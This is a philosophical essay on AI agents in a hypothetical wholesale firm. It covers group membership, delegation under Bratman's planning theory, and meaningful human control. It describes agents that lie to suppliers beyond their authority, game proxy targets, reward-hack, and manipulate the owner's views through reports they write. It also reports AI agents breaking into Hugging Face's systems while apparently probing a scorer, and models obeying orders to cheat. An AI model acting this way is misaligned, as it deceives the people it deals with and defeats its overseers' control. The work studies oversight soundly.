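A member of a group agent is a part whose own agency helps to make up the group's attitudes and actions. Brouwer and colleagues use a similar idea to distinguish a collective agent from a single complicated one. In a collective agent, at least some of the parts are agents, and their agency helps to explain what the whole does. The purchasing agent seems to pass this test. To predict what the wholesaler will do if the importer's deliveries start arriving late, one would consider the purchasing agent's goals and what it knows about other suppliers, but one would not treat the stock ledger as having goals.

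*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) offers a more demanding test for when people and AI systems together form a collective agent. It has three criteria:

- Goal alignment: the parts share a unified set of goals that guides what the whole does. Superficial agreement is not enough, because the AI system's objectives should fit people's core values in varied circumstances.
- Functional complementarity: people and AI systems bring different abilities and achieve together what neither could alone. In medical diagnosis, for example, a doctor understands the patient's circumstances while an AI system finds patterns in large numbers of images.
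- Stable interactivity: they go on working together reliably and adjust to each other as conditions change.

These criteria fit the wholesaler badly. The AI agent shares the owner's goal in the ordinary sense, but even firms staffed entirely by people seldom achieve the deeper kind of alignment, and they can still be agents. Complementarity is a stranger requirement, because the three buyers had much the same skills and each was a member. The AI agent replaced all three, so nobody works beside it on purchasing. It also interacts little with the managers, who mostly look at its orders after a complaint. The criteria better suit a radiologist who reads scans with an AI system every day and learns where it tends to go wrong. They describe a good partnership, which a firm doesn't need in order to be an agent.

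The paper answers the objection of "cognitive bloat", the worry that if contributing to a mind's work is enough to be part of it, then a scholar who looks things up online has a mind that includes Google's servers. It replies that a component is constitutive, rather than merely instrumental, only if it is inseparable from the way the system processes information and indispensable to it. This may exclude the search engine, but it is the wrong test for membership in an organization. The wholesaler's stock database would pass because every order depends on it, while a human buyer whom the owner could replace within a week would fail. The paper also argues that an AI system, unlike a notebook, is active and changes in response to feedback, but that is true of search engines too. One of its notes suggests a more promising test, on which a constitutive contributor takes part in making meaning within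 shared norms, though this requires much more than working together smoothly.

The other objection is that AI lacks practical reason, the human capacity to act on values and lived experience. Critics argue that a program can estimate the risk an offender poses but can't appreciate his remorse, so a judge who consults it is only using a tool. The paper replies that critics idealize how people judge remorse, which involves guesswork and bias, and that collective agency requires the parties to respond to each other reliably, not to share experiences. The reply seems right about shared experience, since the firm would still have bought and sold if its buyers and pricing clerks had had no fellow feeling. But the paper also concedes that today's language models lack understanding and purposes of their own, and it relies on people for evaluative judgement. So the reply shows at most that people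 and AI systems can make up an agent together. It leaves open whether the AI system is a member of that agent, since airport security may also be an agent even though its luggage scanners are not members.

### Commitments and answerability

Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment requires more of a member. As *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* describes it, individuals form a "plural subject" by committing themselves together, and each is then accountable to the others for keeping the commitment. If a human buyer had promised the sales manager enough flour for Easter and then forgotten, the manager could have reproached the buyer, who would have owed the manager an explanation.

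An AI agent can produce an explanation or an apology. But when it goes back on what it said, as Claudius did over the discount codes, people tend to adjust the software or its instructions, and few feel betrayed. The relationship is also unequal, because the owner can rewrite the purchasing agent's goal overnight without owing it an explanation. The paper acknowledges the problem and argues that a hybrid system needs something like joint commitment for its norms to bind it collectively, and that imposing rules on an AI system isn't enough. But none of the paper's three criteria provides that commitment.

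One can reply that human members' commitment is often weak. Ludwig compares joining an organization to accepting a contract without reading the fine print, because a new member may know little about the structure she is accepting. Still, even a half-hearted member can answer for what she did, and she can resign.

It may be a mistake, however, to require this of every member. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox suggests, citing Stephanie Collins's *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023), that an organization can grasp moral considerations through its members, who can say "we have acted wrongly" and do something about it. He doubts that current AI systems can grasp such considerations, but he still counts AI agents as possible members because the human members can provide the moral grasp for the group, although blaming the group for a particular act takes more than that.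 This seems reasonable, since a firm can understand tax law through its accountant without everyone else understanding it, and perhaps it can also answer for itself through some of its members.

### The people who are left

A sceptic could try to avoid the dispute by saying that the four people left at the wholesaler are the group agent and the AI agents are their equipment. Storrs-Fox replies that in many mixed groups the remaining people will not form a group agent. He compares them to the left-handed members of a company. Each left-hander is an agent and belongs to a group agent, but together they don't form a smaller one. Only the company as a whole coordinates them, and they have no goals or actions of their own as left-handers. If AI agents took over every right-hander's post, it is hard to see how that would turn the left-handers into a group agent. The mixed group may then be the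 only group agent.

How far this applies depends on which people remain at the firm. The wholesaler's owner and managers meet and have a way to settle their disagreements about the price of oil, so they may well be a group agent in their own right. Storrs-Fox's comparison would fit better if the firm had kept only a bookkeeper, a receptionist and a cleaner, each of whom dealt with an AI agent and never with the other two.

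His argument also assumes that AI agents can be members. Someone who regards them as equipment can agree with everything he says about left-handers and add that equipment can coordinate people. Railway staff who never meet can run a service together by following the same timetable, even though the timetable is not a member of their organization. But a timetable records decisions people have made, whereas the AI agents in the company Storrs-Fox imagines would make many of the decisions themselves.

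### What each view requires

The purchasing agent that dropped the mill was neither an instrument nor an extension of the operations manager's mind. It would be an instrument only if people made the important decisions, such as whether to keep the mill, and the agent just helped them or carried the decisions out. To extend the manager's mind, it would have to be so closely involved in her thinking that she relied on its assessments of suppliers much as she relies on her own memory.

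The difference between a proxy and a member is harder to see, because both can make decisions that count as the firm's. Garcia-Godinez points out that someone who sells a house through an estate agent doesn't form a group with the agent. Suppose the wholesaler had hired an AI purchasing service that buys for forty wholesalers, keeps its own records and would carry on if this one closed. That service would resemble the outside law firm, and it would be a proxy if it could accept the owner's authorization as binding. The wholesaler's agent instead fills the buyers' old post and works from the firm's records towards the firm's goal. The agent in that post could be a member, rather than the underlying model, which may serve many other firms. A human buyer likewise belongs to the firm only in her role as buyer.

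An AI purchasing agent is probably already a member of the firm if membership requires only that it holds a position there and that its pursuit of a goal helps explain what the firm does. If members must also be able to have obligations to one another, the agent would have to be capable of breaking a promise to the sales manager, not just of failing to do what it said it would.

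## How does an intention survive when an AI agent chooses the means?

The wholesaler's owner forms general intentions and leaves the details to others, as she did when people placed the orders. She needs to know if the purchasing agent's choices still carry out her intentions, whether the agent is a member of the firm or its instrument.

The philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory helps here because it treats an intention as a partial plan. Someone who intends to go to Mexico in March has settled that she will go, but she may not have chosen a flight. Her intention gives her a reason to look for one and to turn down an invitation for the same week. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, lists the norms that Bratman attaches to intentions:

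- Means-end coherence: she has to fill in enough of the plan to reach the end.
- Consistency: the plan has to fit her other intentions and what she believes.
- Stability: she shouldn't reopen the question without a good reason, since the point of deciding is to avoid deciding again every morning.

In a plan hierarchy, more specific plans fill in a general intention, and each plan serves the one above it. A traveller who plans alone can check that the flight suits the trip. In a firm, one person may have the aim while others fill in the plan, possibly without anyone seeing all of it.

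### Carrying out somebody else's plan

Bratman first extended the theory to small groups. Two people share an intention to cook dinner if each intends that they cook it, partly through the other's intention and by following sub-plans that fit together, and if all this is common knowledge between them. Shapiro imagines one cook who means to deglaze the pan with water while the other secretly swaps the water for wine. They make dinner, but not in a way they both planned. They can share the intention without agreeing about the pan from the start, but they must be willing to settle the disagreement.

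Shapiro argues that this account needs two changes before it can describe a large organization. One is to include authority. When friends make one of themselves captain of a sailing boat, they let her settle disagreements by giving orders, which takes less time and effort than bargaining. A captain who gives an order intends the crew to adopt it as one of their own sub-plans and to adjust their other plans to fit.

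The other change concerns commitment. Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he tells them. He has Baker scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker doesn't mind, because Abel will pay him anyway. Baker evidently never intended that the two of them paint the house, only that he do his own part. But if Charlie changes his mind and finishes, they have still intentionally painted it together. Shapiro concludes that people can carry out a plan whose aim they don't share. Someone must have designed the plan for them, and most of them must accept it, which means doing their own parts and letting the others do theirs. They must also settle disputes openly and peacefully, and all this must be common knowledge.

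The purchasing agent has no stake in the wholesaler, but that alone doesn't stop it from carrying out the owner's plan. Some of the human buyers may have carried it out while caring only about their wages.

Another of Shapiro's points fits AI agents less well. He expects that uncommitted workers will usually need detailed guidance, because they have no reason of their own to fill gaps in the plan. Baker, for example, wouldn't have looked for a new painter. People who design a joint activity for themselves must intend that it succeed, or they would have no reason to finish planning it. The purchasing agent has no commitment to the firm's success, yet it gets little guidance and plans most of the purchasing itself. It keeps planning because it has a target, so if a supplier drops out, it looks for another. Because the agent plans to meet a target rather than out of commitment, its usefulness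 to the firm depends heavily on how well the target matches the aim.

### Decisions without an agreed reason

Bratman has since extended his theory to institutions. As Roth (2023) explains in a review of Bratman's 2022 book *Shared and Institutional Agency*, this view holds that an institution runs on social rules, including rules of procedure for settling what to do. A "kernel" of people share a policy of following a rule, while others in the "penumbra" go along with it for their own reasons, such as convenience. The institution intends what it has decided if the procedure produced the decision and the decision leads people to look for means and drop conflicting projects.

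An organization's intention can survive even if its members don't agree on the reason for it. *Bratman on institutional agency* (Brown, 2025) discusses Bratman's example of a company that decides to send medical supplies to a country. Some of its people want to relieve suffering, others to keep a promise to donors or comply with the law, and the company doesn't have to choose between these reasons.

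When people agree on a goal but not on the reason for it, the disagreement becomes a problem once somebody has to choose the means. Suppose the wholesaler decides to cut costs. The finance manager wants to free up cash for a second depot, and the sales manager wants to lower prices. Buying in bulk would reduce the cost of each item, which helps the sales manager, but it would tie up cash that the finance manager wants for the depot. A human buyer could ask colleagues about their reasons, but an AI agent whose instructions mention only costs has no basis for weighing them.

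The firm could write its reason into the decision. Bratman calls this "induced teleology", and says that what people then do under the decision has to respond to the stated further aim. Brown objects that the stated aim may not be the real one. In her example, an oil company resolves to reduce its activity in a river delta to protect the birds, but its real reason is to attract customers and investors who care about the environment. This objection is stronger when an AI agent does the work. A long-serving buyer would know how seriously to take the firm's policy of supporting local producers, but an AI agent that has only the policy might buy expensive local cheese for years.

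Roth also doubts that a decision is an intention just because it plays the role of one, since a person's intentions belong to a rich set of other attitudes that make sense of them. He thinks Bratman can answer that the attitudes of an institution's people provide this background for its decisions. This answer becomes weaker as AI agents take over more of the institution's roles, unless their states can be part of the background too.

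### A 5% saving, step by step

Suppose the wholesaler spends £4 million a year, of which £2.5 million goes on stock. The owner decides that costs must fall by 5%, or £200,000, and leaves the operations manager to decide how. The manager can't cut wages or reopen the warehouse contract this year, so she decides to cut the stock budget by the full £200,000, or 8%. She gives the purchasing agent a target of paying 8% less per item than last year while keeping the shelves full, and forbids contracts longer than twelve months.

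The agent replaces the packaging supplier. It triples the size of its cooking oil orders to get a discount. It also persuades a cheese maker to lower its price by falsely claiming that a rival has offered to charge less.

| Choice or result | Who chose it | What the owner had in mind | Within the authority she gave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut costs by 5% | Owner | Intended it | Her own decision |
| Save the whole sum on stock | Operations manager | Foresaw that stock would bear most of it | Yes |
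| Replace the packaging supplier | Purchasing agent | Never considered this supplier | Yes |
| Some suppliers lose a big customer | Nobody directly | Merely foresaw it | Yes |
| Order oil in larger lots | Purchasing agent | Never considered it | Yes |
| Invent a rival offer | Purchasing agent | Never considered it | No |

The table needs two columns for the owner because authorizing something is different from intending it, not a weaker form of it. She authorized the oil orders without ever thinking of them, as in Ludwig's power-of-attorney example. The last row is a matter of judgement, because the manager's written limits covered only the length of contracts. But an employer who hires someone as a buyer doesn't normally have to add that the job excludes lying to suppliers.

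Planning theory offers a way to distinguish what the owner intended from what she merely foresaw. If she intends a result and it doesn't happen, she is under pressure to find another way to achieve it. For example, if costs had fallen by only 2%, she would have had to find another way to cut them. The old packaging supplier's loss was not part of her plan, because she would have had nothing to put right if the supplier had found a new customer within a week.

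The same test helps with the pricing agent that drove away the small cafés. If the agent expected the cafés to stay and pay more, their departure was a side effect. But if it was counting on them to take their costly small orders elsewhere, losing them was its means of improving the margin, and it would probably have raised prices again if they had stayed. The firm can check this more easily than it could with a human pricing clerk, by rerunning the agent on invented data in which the cafés accept the increase. If the agent keeps raising prices until they leave, it has carried out the owner's intention to improve the margin, but through a plan she never had.

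### Three ways for delegation to fail

The owner's aim may survive the invented offer, because the lie saves money. But she gave the agent no authority to lie, so she can fairly say it exceeded its powers.

The second kind of failure is an unwanted side effect. Suppose the packaging supplier, which depended on the wholesaler, closes, and the owner is horrified because she has known the family for twenty years. The agent stayed within its authority and served her aim. A more obedient agent would have done the same, so the manager would need to tell the agent what else the owner cares about.

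The oil is an example of the third case, in which the agent pursues the measure instead of the aim. The price per item falls by 8%, as the manager required. But the warehouse contractor's charge for extra space and the oil that goes rancid together cost £90,000. The firm saves £110,000, less than 3% of its costs, even though it fully meets its purchasing target.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes two ways this failure can happen. In reward misspecification, the designers give a system an incomplete objective. In reward hacking, the system exploits a loophole in its objective and scores well while defeating the designers' purpose. The oil is an example of reward misspecification, since the manager left storage out of the target. If the agent had bought smaller tins to lower the price of each one, that would have been closer to reward hacking.

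One act can combine these failures. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. That explanation doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to have chosen the attack.

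### Vague instructions and dishonest results

The cheese maker might suspect that somebody at the wholesaler wanted the lie but was careful not to ask for it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this possibility. In most of them, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a higher number than the one rolled paid more.

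The first study randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. Participants in the other groups each instructed a simple program to report for them:

- Some wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls. About 75% asked for honest reports.
- Some chose one of three sets of training examples, which ranged from honest to thoroughly dishonest. About 50% chose the honest set.
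- Some set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Only about 15% chose full accuracy.

In a second study, with 801 people, those in the last three groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the proportions among those who delegated were much the same. The fall in honesty when people wrote explicit rules surprised the researchers. The measure used for the dial is a little strict, since it counts anyone who moved the dial one notch away from accuracy as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the sizes of the reported rolls instead.

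Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for an AI model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked for more of it from the machine. The 975 people who acted as human agents earned more if they reported what the instruction's writer wanted, yet about half refused orders to cheat fully. In a later experiment, people's earnings were subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They asked for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average and a human agent 85.0%. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the orders to cheat fully, while AI models carried out about 95% in the die task and about 60% in the tax task.

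These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are poor evidence of how often current models would obey. This doesn't weaken the dial results, because the program behind the dial was a simple algorithm and the dishonesty came from the people who set it. In these experiments, a dishonest intention was much more likely to survive when people delegated to a machine than when they delegated to another person.

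### Does a vague instruction hide an intention or remove it?

One participant in the die task, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), asked the machine to do what it thought was right and added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". This reads as a clear hint, because the rolls were fixed and the only way to earn more was to misreport them. Someone who understood the game and turned the dial to "maximize profit" also intended the misreporting, even though the label didn't mention it.

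But hiding explains only part of the result. The researchers assigned people at random, so the groups should have been about equally willing to cheat at the start. If everyone who used the dial dishonestly had already meant to cheat, a similar share of the people writing rules should have written dishonest ones, but far fewer did. So the dial seems to have helped people form an intention that many of them would have balked at if they'd had to spell it out. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to see themselves as dishonest.

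People can also use one another this way. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people who delegated a decision about sharing money tended to pick the agents who would give away least. Its own result, as the title suggests, is that delegating to artificial agents encourages prosocial behavior in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. So delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse.

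Purchasing differs from the die game because there are many honest ways to pay less for cheese. The operations manager may have set the 8% target without considering that the agent might invent offers. One test is what she would have said if the agent had asked her before inventing one. If she would have forbidden it, she never had the intention, and the lie was the agent's alone. If she would have been annoyed that it asked, she was willing to let it lie but left that out of the instruction. If she would have had to stop and think, she had no intention either way, and the vague target let her avoid forming one.

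Her position changes once she sees the results. If she finds the invented offer in the agent's records and leaves the instructions as they are, she can't say next time that she never considered it. If she stops reading the records so as not to find out, she is doing roughly what the people with the dial did. (Courts have their own rules about when a company counts as knowing something.)

### Passing on authority with its limits

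Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that delegating to an AI agent involves passing on authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, so whoever delegates should make roles, limits and intentions clear. They think an agent's freedom should depend on the task, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could check the result and whether anyone could undo it. On this view, the purchasing agent could collect quotes fairly freely but would need tighter limits when placing orders.

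Their main safeguard is "contract-first decomposition", which allows an agent to delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too vague or too expensive to check, the agent should split the task into smaller pieces until each one can be verified. The specification for each piece should set out the role, the resources available, how often to report, and whether the agent may only carry out a narrow instruction or may also set sub-goals and delegate work. Whoever delegated the work should keep monitoring it and be able to reassign it, for instance when the agent overspends or the objective changes.

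Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from the study of human organizations, meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If one agent instructs a second, which instructs a third, and each accepts whatever its safety rules don't forbid, a small early misunderstanding can grow with each handoff. They want agents to query an instruction, or ask a person to confirm it, when it is permissible but ambiguous in context.

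These are design proposals, not trial results. Contract-first decomposition would handle some cases of exceeded authority well, since the length of a contract is easy to check exactly. But it could make the third kind of failure worse. The operations manager had already reduced a broad aim to a piece that was easy to verify, which is how storage costs came to be overlooked.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. In the die task, three of the four models still mostly obeyed orders to cheat after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. A flat ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's own instruction, worked best. But people can write such a ban only for a wrong they have foreseen, and the manager hadn't foreseen invented offers.

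She could also have told the agent the reason for the target. An agent that knew the owner wanted lower total costs might have seen that the bulk oil cost more overall, if someone had also given it the warehouse bills.

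## When do people still direct an organization staffed by AI?

The wholesaler's owner can switch off the pricing agent, just as she could once have dismissed the pricing clerks, but being able to stop the agent doesn't mean she directs it. On most days she doesn't look at the prices. If she still directs the firm on those days, the agent's behaviour must depend on what she wants even when she isn't paying attention.

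The account of control that fits this case best comes from a debate about weapons. Many governments had agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, without a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply one. They thought it wasn't enough to have a person "in the loop", since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. (Overloaded human reviewers can end up in much the same position.)

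### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from how a person controls her own actions. The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control and give two conditions for it. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act otherwise would make a difference in a fair range of circumstances. A man with agoraphobia fails this condition if he sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street but can't. The process must also be the person's own, which means that she has taken responsibility for it. If she knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she must answer for the result. Someone acting under brainwashing may still respond to reasons, but through a process that isn't his own.

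Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act and turn each condition into a requirement the system must meet.

- Tracking: the system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". It must also respond to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. It is enough if the person is "in the position to understand" these things.

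Tracking concerns what the system would do if things were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a year of prices that the owner likes doesn't establish that the pricing agent tracks her reasons, because the prices she wanted may have coincided with the prices that raised the margin.

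A drunk driver can't control the car at the moment of the crash, but he is still responsible because he chose earlier to drink. Tracing extends this idea to autonomous systems, where responsibility may lead back to a different person, such as a designer or a manager.

### Near and distant reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, explain how a shop owner could be in control of the price of a tin of tomatoes without ever having set it. They arrange reasons on a scale by how closely each bears on what a system does. For a car, the nearest reasons are intentions to brake or steer right. The driver's plan to get home safely is further away, and the norms and values of the society that made the traffic laws are further still. Distant reasons are usually more complex, and they affect behaviour through nearer ones. The scale draws on Bratman's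 distinction between immediate intentions and plans, and extends beyond one person's plans to other people's reasons.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's main example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry. The car responded to the driver's immediate intentions, since it would have slowed if he had braked. But it didn't respond to his plan to arrive safely. It failed to detect the lorry, and it had no way to recognize that he wasn't ready to take over and respond by pulling in. They conclude that more automation can sometimes bring more human control, if it makes the car respond better to what people want.

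By the same reasoning, a distant executive may control prices better than a manager who adjusts them every day, if the prices respond to the executive's plans. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio even allow that a company or a state can be in control. But they warn against counting people as in control when those people hold "very loose reins" and their general plans pass through processes they don't understand. The owner's distance therefore doesn't rule out control, but she needs more than a broad wish that the business do well.

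### Changing one reason at a time

The firm can also test tracking by rerunning the pricing agent on the same sales data and changing one reason at a time. Suppose a flood closes the main roads, and the owner forbids price rises until they reopen because she doesn't want to profit from the emergency. If the agent leaves the price list alone but withdraws the usual discounts, so that most customers pay more, it has followed her instruction without responding to her reason for it.

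Suppose the sales manager lowers the minimum order for a 5% discount from £300 to £150 to win back the small cafés. The agent applies the new rule correctly, but it also raises the prices of the goods that small cafés buy most, because the discount has reduced the margin. The manager would find nothing wrong if he checked only whether the agent was following his rule. He would have to look at what the cafés paid in total to see that the agent was defeating his plan.

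Customers' interests are harder to test. Suppose the agent charges 20% more to cafés that no other wholesaler delivers to. If the owner tells it not to exploit customers who have nowhere else to go, and it stops, it is responding to her reasons. If she has never said anything, whether it responds to her reasons depends on what she wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who, for military advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. They argue that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it tracks her reasons, however bad they are. By the same reasoning, the owner is in control of the prices if she is happy to exploit isolated cafés, but not if she would be horrified to find out.

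Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple policy for such conflicts. The system responds to a near reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one, and among the reasons that remain it follows the nearest. Under this policy the agent would put the owner's long-term plan to keep small customers ahead of the margin target, if somebody had given the agent that plan. The agent doesn't have to apply the policy alone, because the "system" includes the people around it. If the sales manager compares café bills before and after every rule change and corrects the agent, the firm tracks his reason even though the agent alone doesn't.

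He would have to look at more than one month's bills. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI secretary for the head of a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, the refusal is easy to defend, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who need supervision. The pricing agent could lose the small cafés in the same way, through a series of 1% rises that nobody would question.

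### Whom the prices lead back to

Suppose the company that sold the pricing agent knows that the agent will change any price or discount its instructions don't fix. The contract leaves the buyer responsible for the results, so the seller gives no further thought to what customers pay. The owner accepts that she must answer for the firm's prices, but she believes the agent makes only the small adjustments the clerks used to make. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same division between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that tracing fails because nobody both understands the system and recognizes their own responsibility for what it does.

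Tracking could still succeed in this firm. If the seller had trained the agent well, it might keep prices down during the flood, help the sales manager win back the cafés and charge isolated customers fairly. These would be the prices the owner wanted, but if the next software update changed how the agent treated discounts, nobody would be in a good position to notice.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the owner learns exactly how the agent works and finds that it can only take account of the margin. She wants to keep the small cafés, but nobody has time to set prices by hand before Christmas, so she uses the agent anyway and tells her managers that she will answer for the consequences. Its prices drive the cafés away. The outcome traces back to her as clearly as the crash does to the drunk driver, but the agent did not track her reasons for keeping the cafés.

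The condition that people be "in the position to understand" is better read strictly, since it would otherwise exclude very little. If an unread manual were enough, nearly every firm would pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to require more, because they doubt that commanders can assess a complicated weapon merely because official procedures require it. They also think that tracing may fail if commanders don't feel that the system's actions are their own.

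The 2018 conditions do not require the person whose reasons the system tracks to be the person who understands it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, treats it as satisfied as long as both conditions apply to some of the many people involved. In a firm, the pricing agent could follow the finance manager's wish for a higher margin while only the sales manager, who would rather have kept the cafés, understood the agent and felt responsible. The finance manager could then change the prices without knowing what would follow, while the sales manager could only explain them. People would be in control in a sense, but the firm would be badly directed unless the two managers had to decide together or the owner decided for them.

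### The responsibility gap

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were responding partly to a problem that Matthias (2004) raised in *The responsibility gap*. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that, in principle, neither can predict how a machine that learns will behave, so neither can fairly be held responsible. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

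Employers have never had complete control over the people who work for them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes an authoritative summary of American agency law, according to which a principal's control is incomplete in practice because "no agent is an automaton". The wholesaler's owner couldn't predict everything her clerks would do, but a clerk who overcharged a customer could be blamed for it. When an AI agent takes over a clerk's job, the owner still can't predict everything it will do, and she may be the only person left to hold responsible.

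Tracking and tracing are meant to prevent such a gap through the design of the machine, the organization and people's training. They don't fill it afterwards. If the seller and the owner each have half of the required understanding, the account implies a gap.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that the people who chose to delegate are responsible for the harm, even when they didn't foresee it. She divides that choice into three levels: somebody hands the task over, regulators approve the system for such tasks, and developers set the limits within which it works. At the wholesaler, these people would be the owner, the software's developers, and any regulator that had approved the software. Porter attributes what the system does to each of them as fully as if they had done it themselves.

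Porter's reason is that delegating inherently involves losing control of the details. A boss who asks an employee to arrange a meeting no longer controls which room he picks. Starting a process isn't enough to make someone responsible for its results, since a person who organizes a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. But people who delegate also authorize the system to act for them, and Porter thinks this makes the results theirs.

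Porter separates this from blame. In her view, people who delegate deserve blame if they were negligent, if they ignored questions such as whether the risks fell unfairly on others, or if their purpose didn't justify the risk. She doesn't accept convenience or private profit as sufficient justification. If the pricing agent unexpectedly put a café out of business, an owner who had used it only to get a better margin would be to blame, however careful she had been. This seems too strict. Firms impose risks for profit whenever they send out a delivery van, and we don't usually blame them for an accident unless somebody was careless. Porter replies in effect that delegating to a machine adds new kinds of harm and weakens control. That justifies taking more care, but it doesn't make every careful commercial use blameworthy.

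The claim about attribution is more convincing, but it doesn't show who directs the firm. The owner could remain responsible for every price on the list even after her wishes had stopped affecting them.

### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the relevant reasons must belong to human beings, who may be users, designers or legislators. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) similarly describes tracking as a way to uncover the human will behind a system. With so many people to choose from, almost any price will suit somebody's reasons. If the finance manager wants a higher margin and the sales manager wants to keep the cafés, an agent that pursues the margin tracks the finance manager's reasons but not the sales manager's. The scale of near and distant reasons doesn't help much, because both managers have long-term plans for the firm. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept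 that the choice of which reasons to track is a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree.

A firm has at least already assigned powers to its people. Baum and colleagues argue that the relevant reasons are those a person has because of her role. The head of the research group has a duty to make time for students because she supervises them. At the wholesaler, the finance manager's reasons would matter for questions of cash, and the owner's would settle a conflict between the finance and sales managers. Baum and colleagues propose that people write a "normative agenda" before an agent starts work, setting out the agent's purposes and limits, the considerations it should weigh and when it must turn to a person. People would then inspect what the agent has done and revise the agenda.

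This is promising for one person with an AI secretary. But Baum and colleagues leave out cases where several people share oversight, agents negotiate with each other, or the principal is an institution. An organization staffed by AI may involve all three at once.

People direct the wholesaler only if the reasons its pricing agent tracks ultimately come from people. Tracking the wholesaler's own reasons isn't enough. Some of its aims and beliefs now depend on the agent, so the agent could meet that requirement partly by tracking itself.

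### An agent that reads people well

Suppose a better pricing agent reads the firm's messages and works out what the owner cares about. It doesn't raise prices during the flood, though she hasn't told it not to, and it favors the small cafés because she has always liked them. Soon she stops giving instructions because the prices are already what she would have asked for. The agent passes the tracking test very well, but nobody seems to be directing it.

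One answer is that she directs the agent without effort, as a passenger directs a driver who knows where she wants to go. If she changed her mind about the cafés, the prices would change. This is real influence, and it would be odd to say that she had more control over an agent that needed constant correction.

But the answer works only where she has a view. When a new question comes up, such as whether to serve a rival wholesaler's customers, the agent may act on a prediction of what she would decide if she thought about it. If she never does, the agent has no decision of hers to follow. The agent may also influence her views. For example, if it writes the weekly sales report, it may persuade her to like its prices, and her opinions will then match the prices even though she isn't in control. The firm could check by giving her figures from another source. If she changes her mind, the prices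 should follow, rather than her returning to her old view after the next report.

Veluwenkamp (2022) raises a related problem in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. He argues that a system must track reasons that count in favour of an action, not just whatever motivates people. On many consequentialist views, these reasons are the same for everybody. An agent that tracked them perfectly would do the right thing, but this wouldn't show who controlled it. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons tied to a role belong to a particular person. This helps if the agent responds to the reasons the owner has because of her role, but she still doesn't have to make a decision.

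### More than someone to blame

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the main purpose of tracing is to prevent harm rather than to make sure somebody takes the blame, because it requires people who are able and motivated to step in before things go wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with AI agents that work across organizations, recommends attaching accountability to roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive person after a failure, and keeping logs of what each agent did and passed on. These measures make sense at the wholesaler, where the purchasing agent's costs affect the pricing agent's prices and no single person may have made the decisive choice. But if the firm names the sales manager as the pricing agent's "system owner" and he has no idea what it would do in a flood, the firm still fails tracing, even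 though it has someone to blame.

Baum and colleagues distinguish answering for something from being blamed for it. A café owner whose bill has doubled could demand an explanation from the wholesaler's owner. The wholesaler's owner would owe one even if she had done everything right, because she had the chance to take precautions. She might justify the prices, or admit they were wrong but show that she couldn't reasonably have known. Baum and colleagues also concede that written agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control when nobody acts on them.

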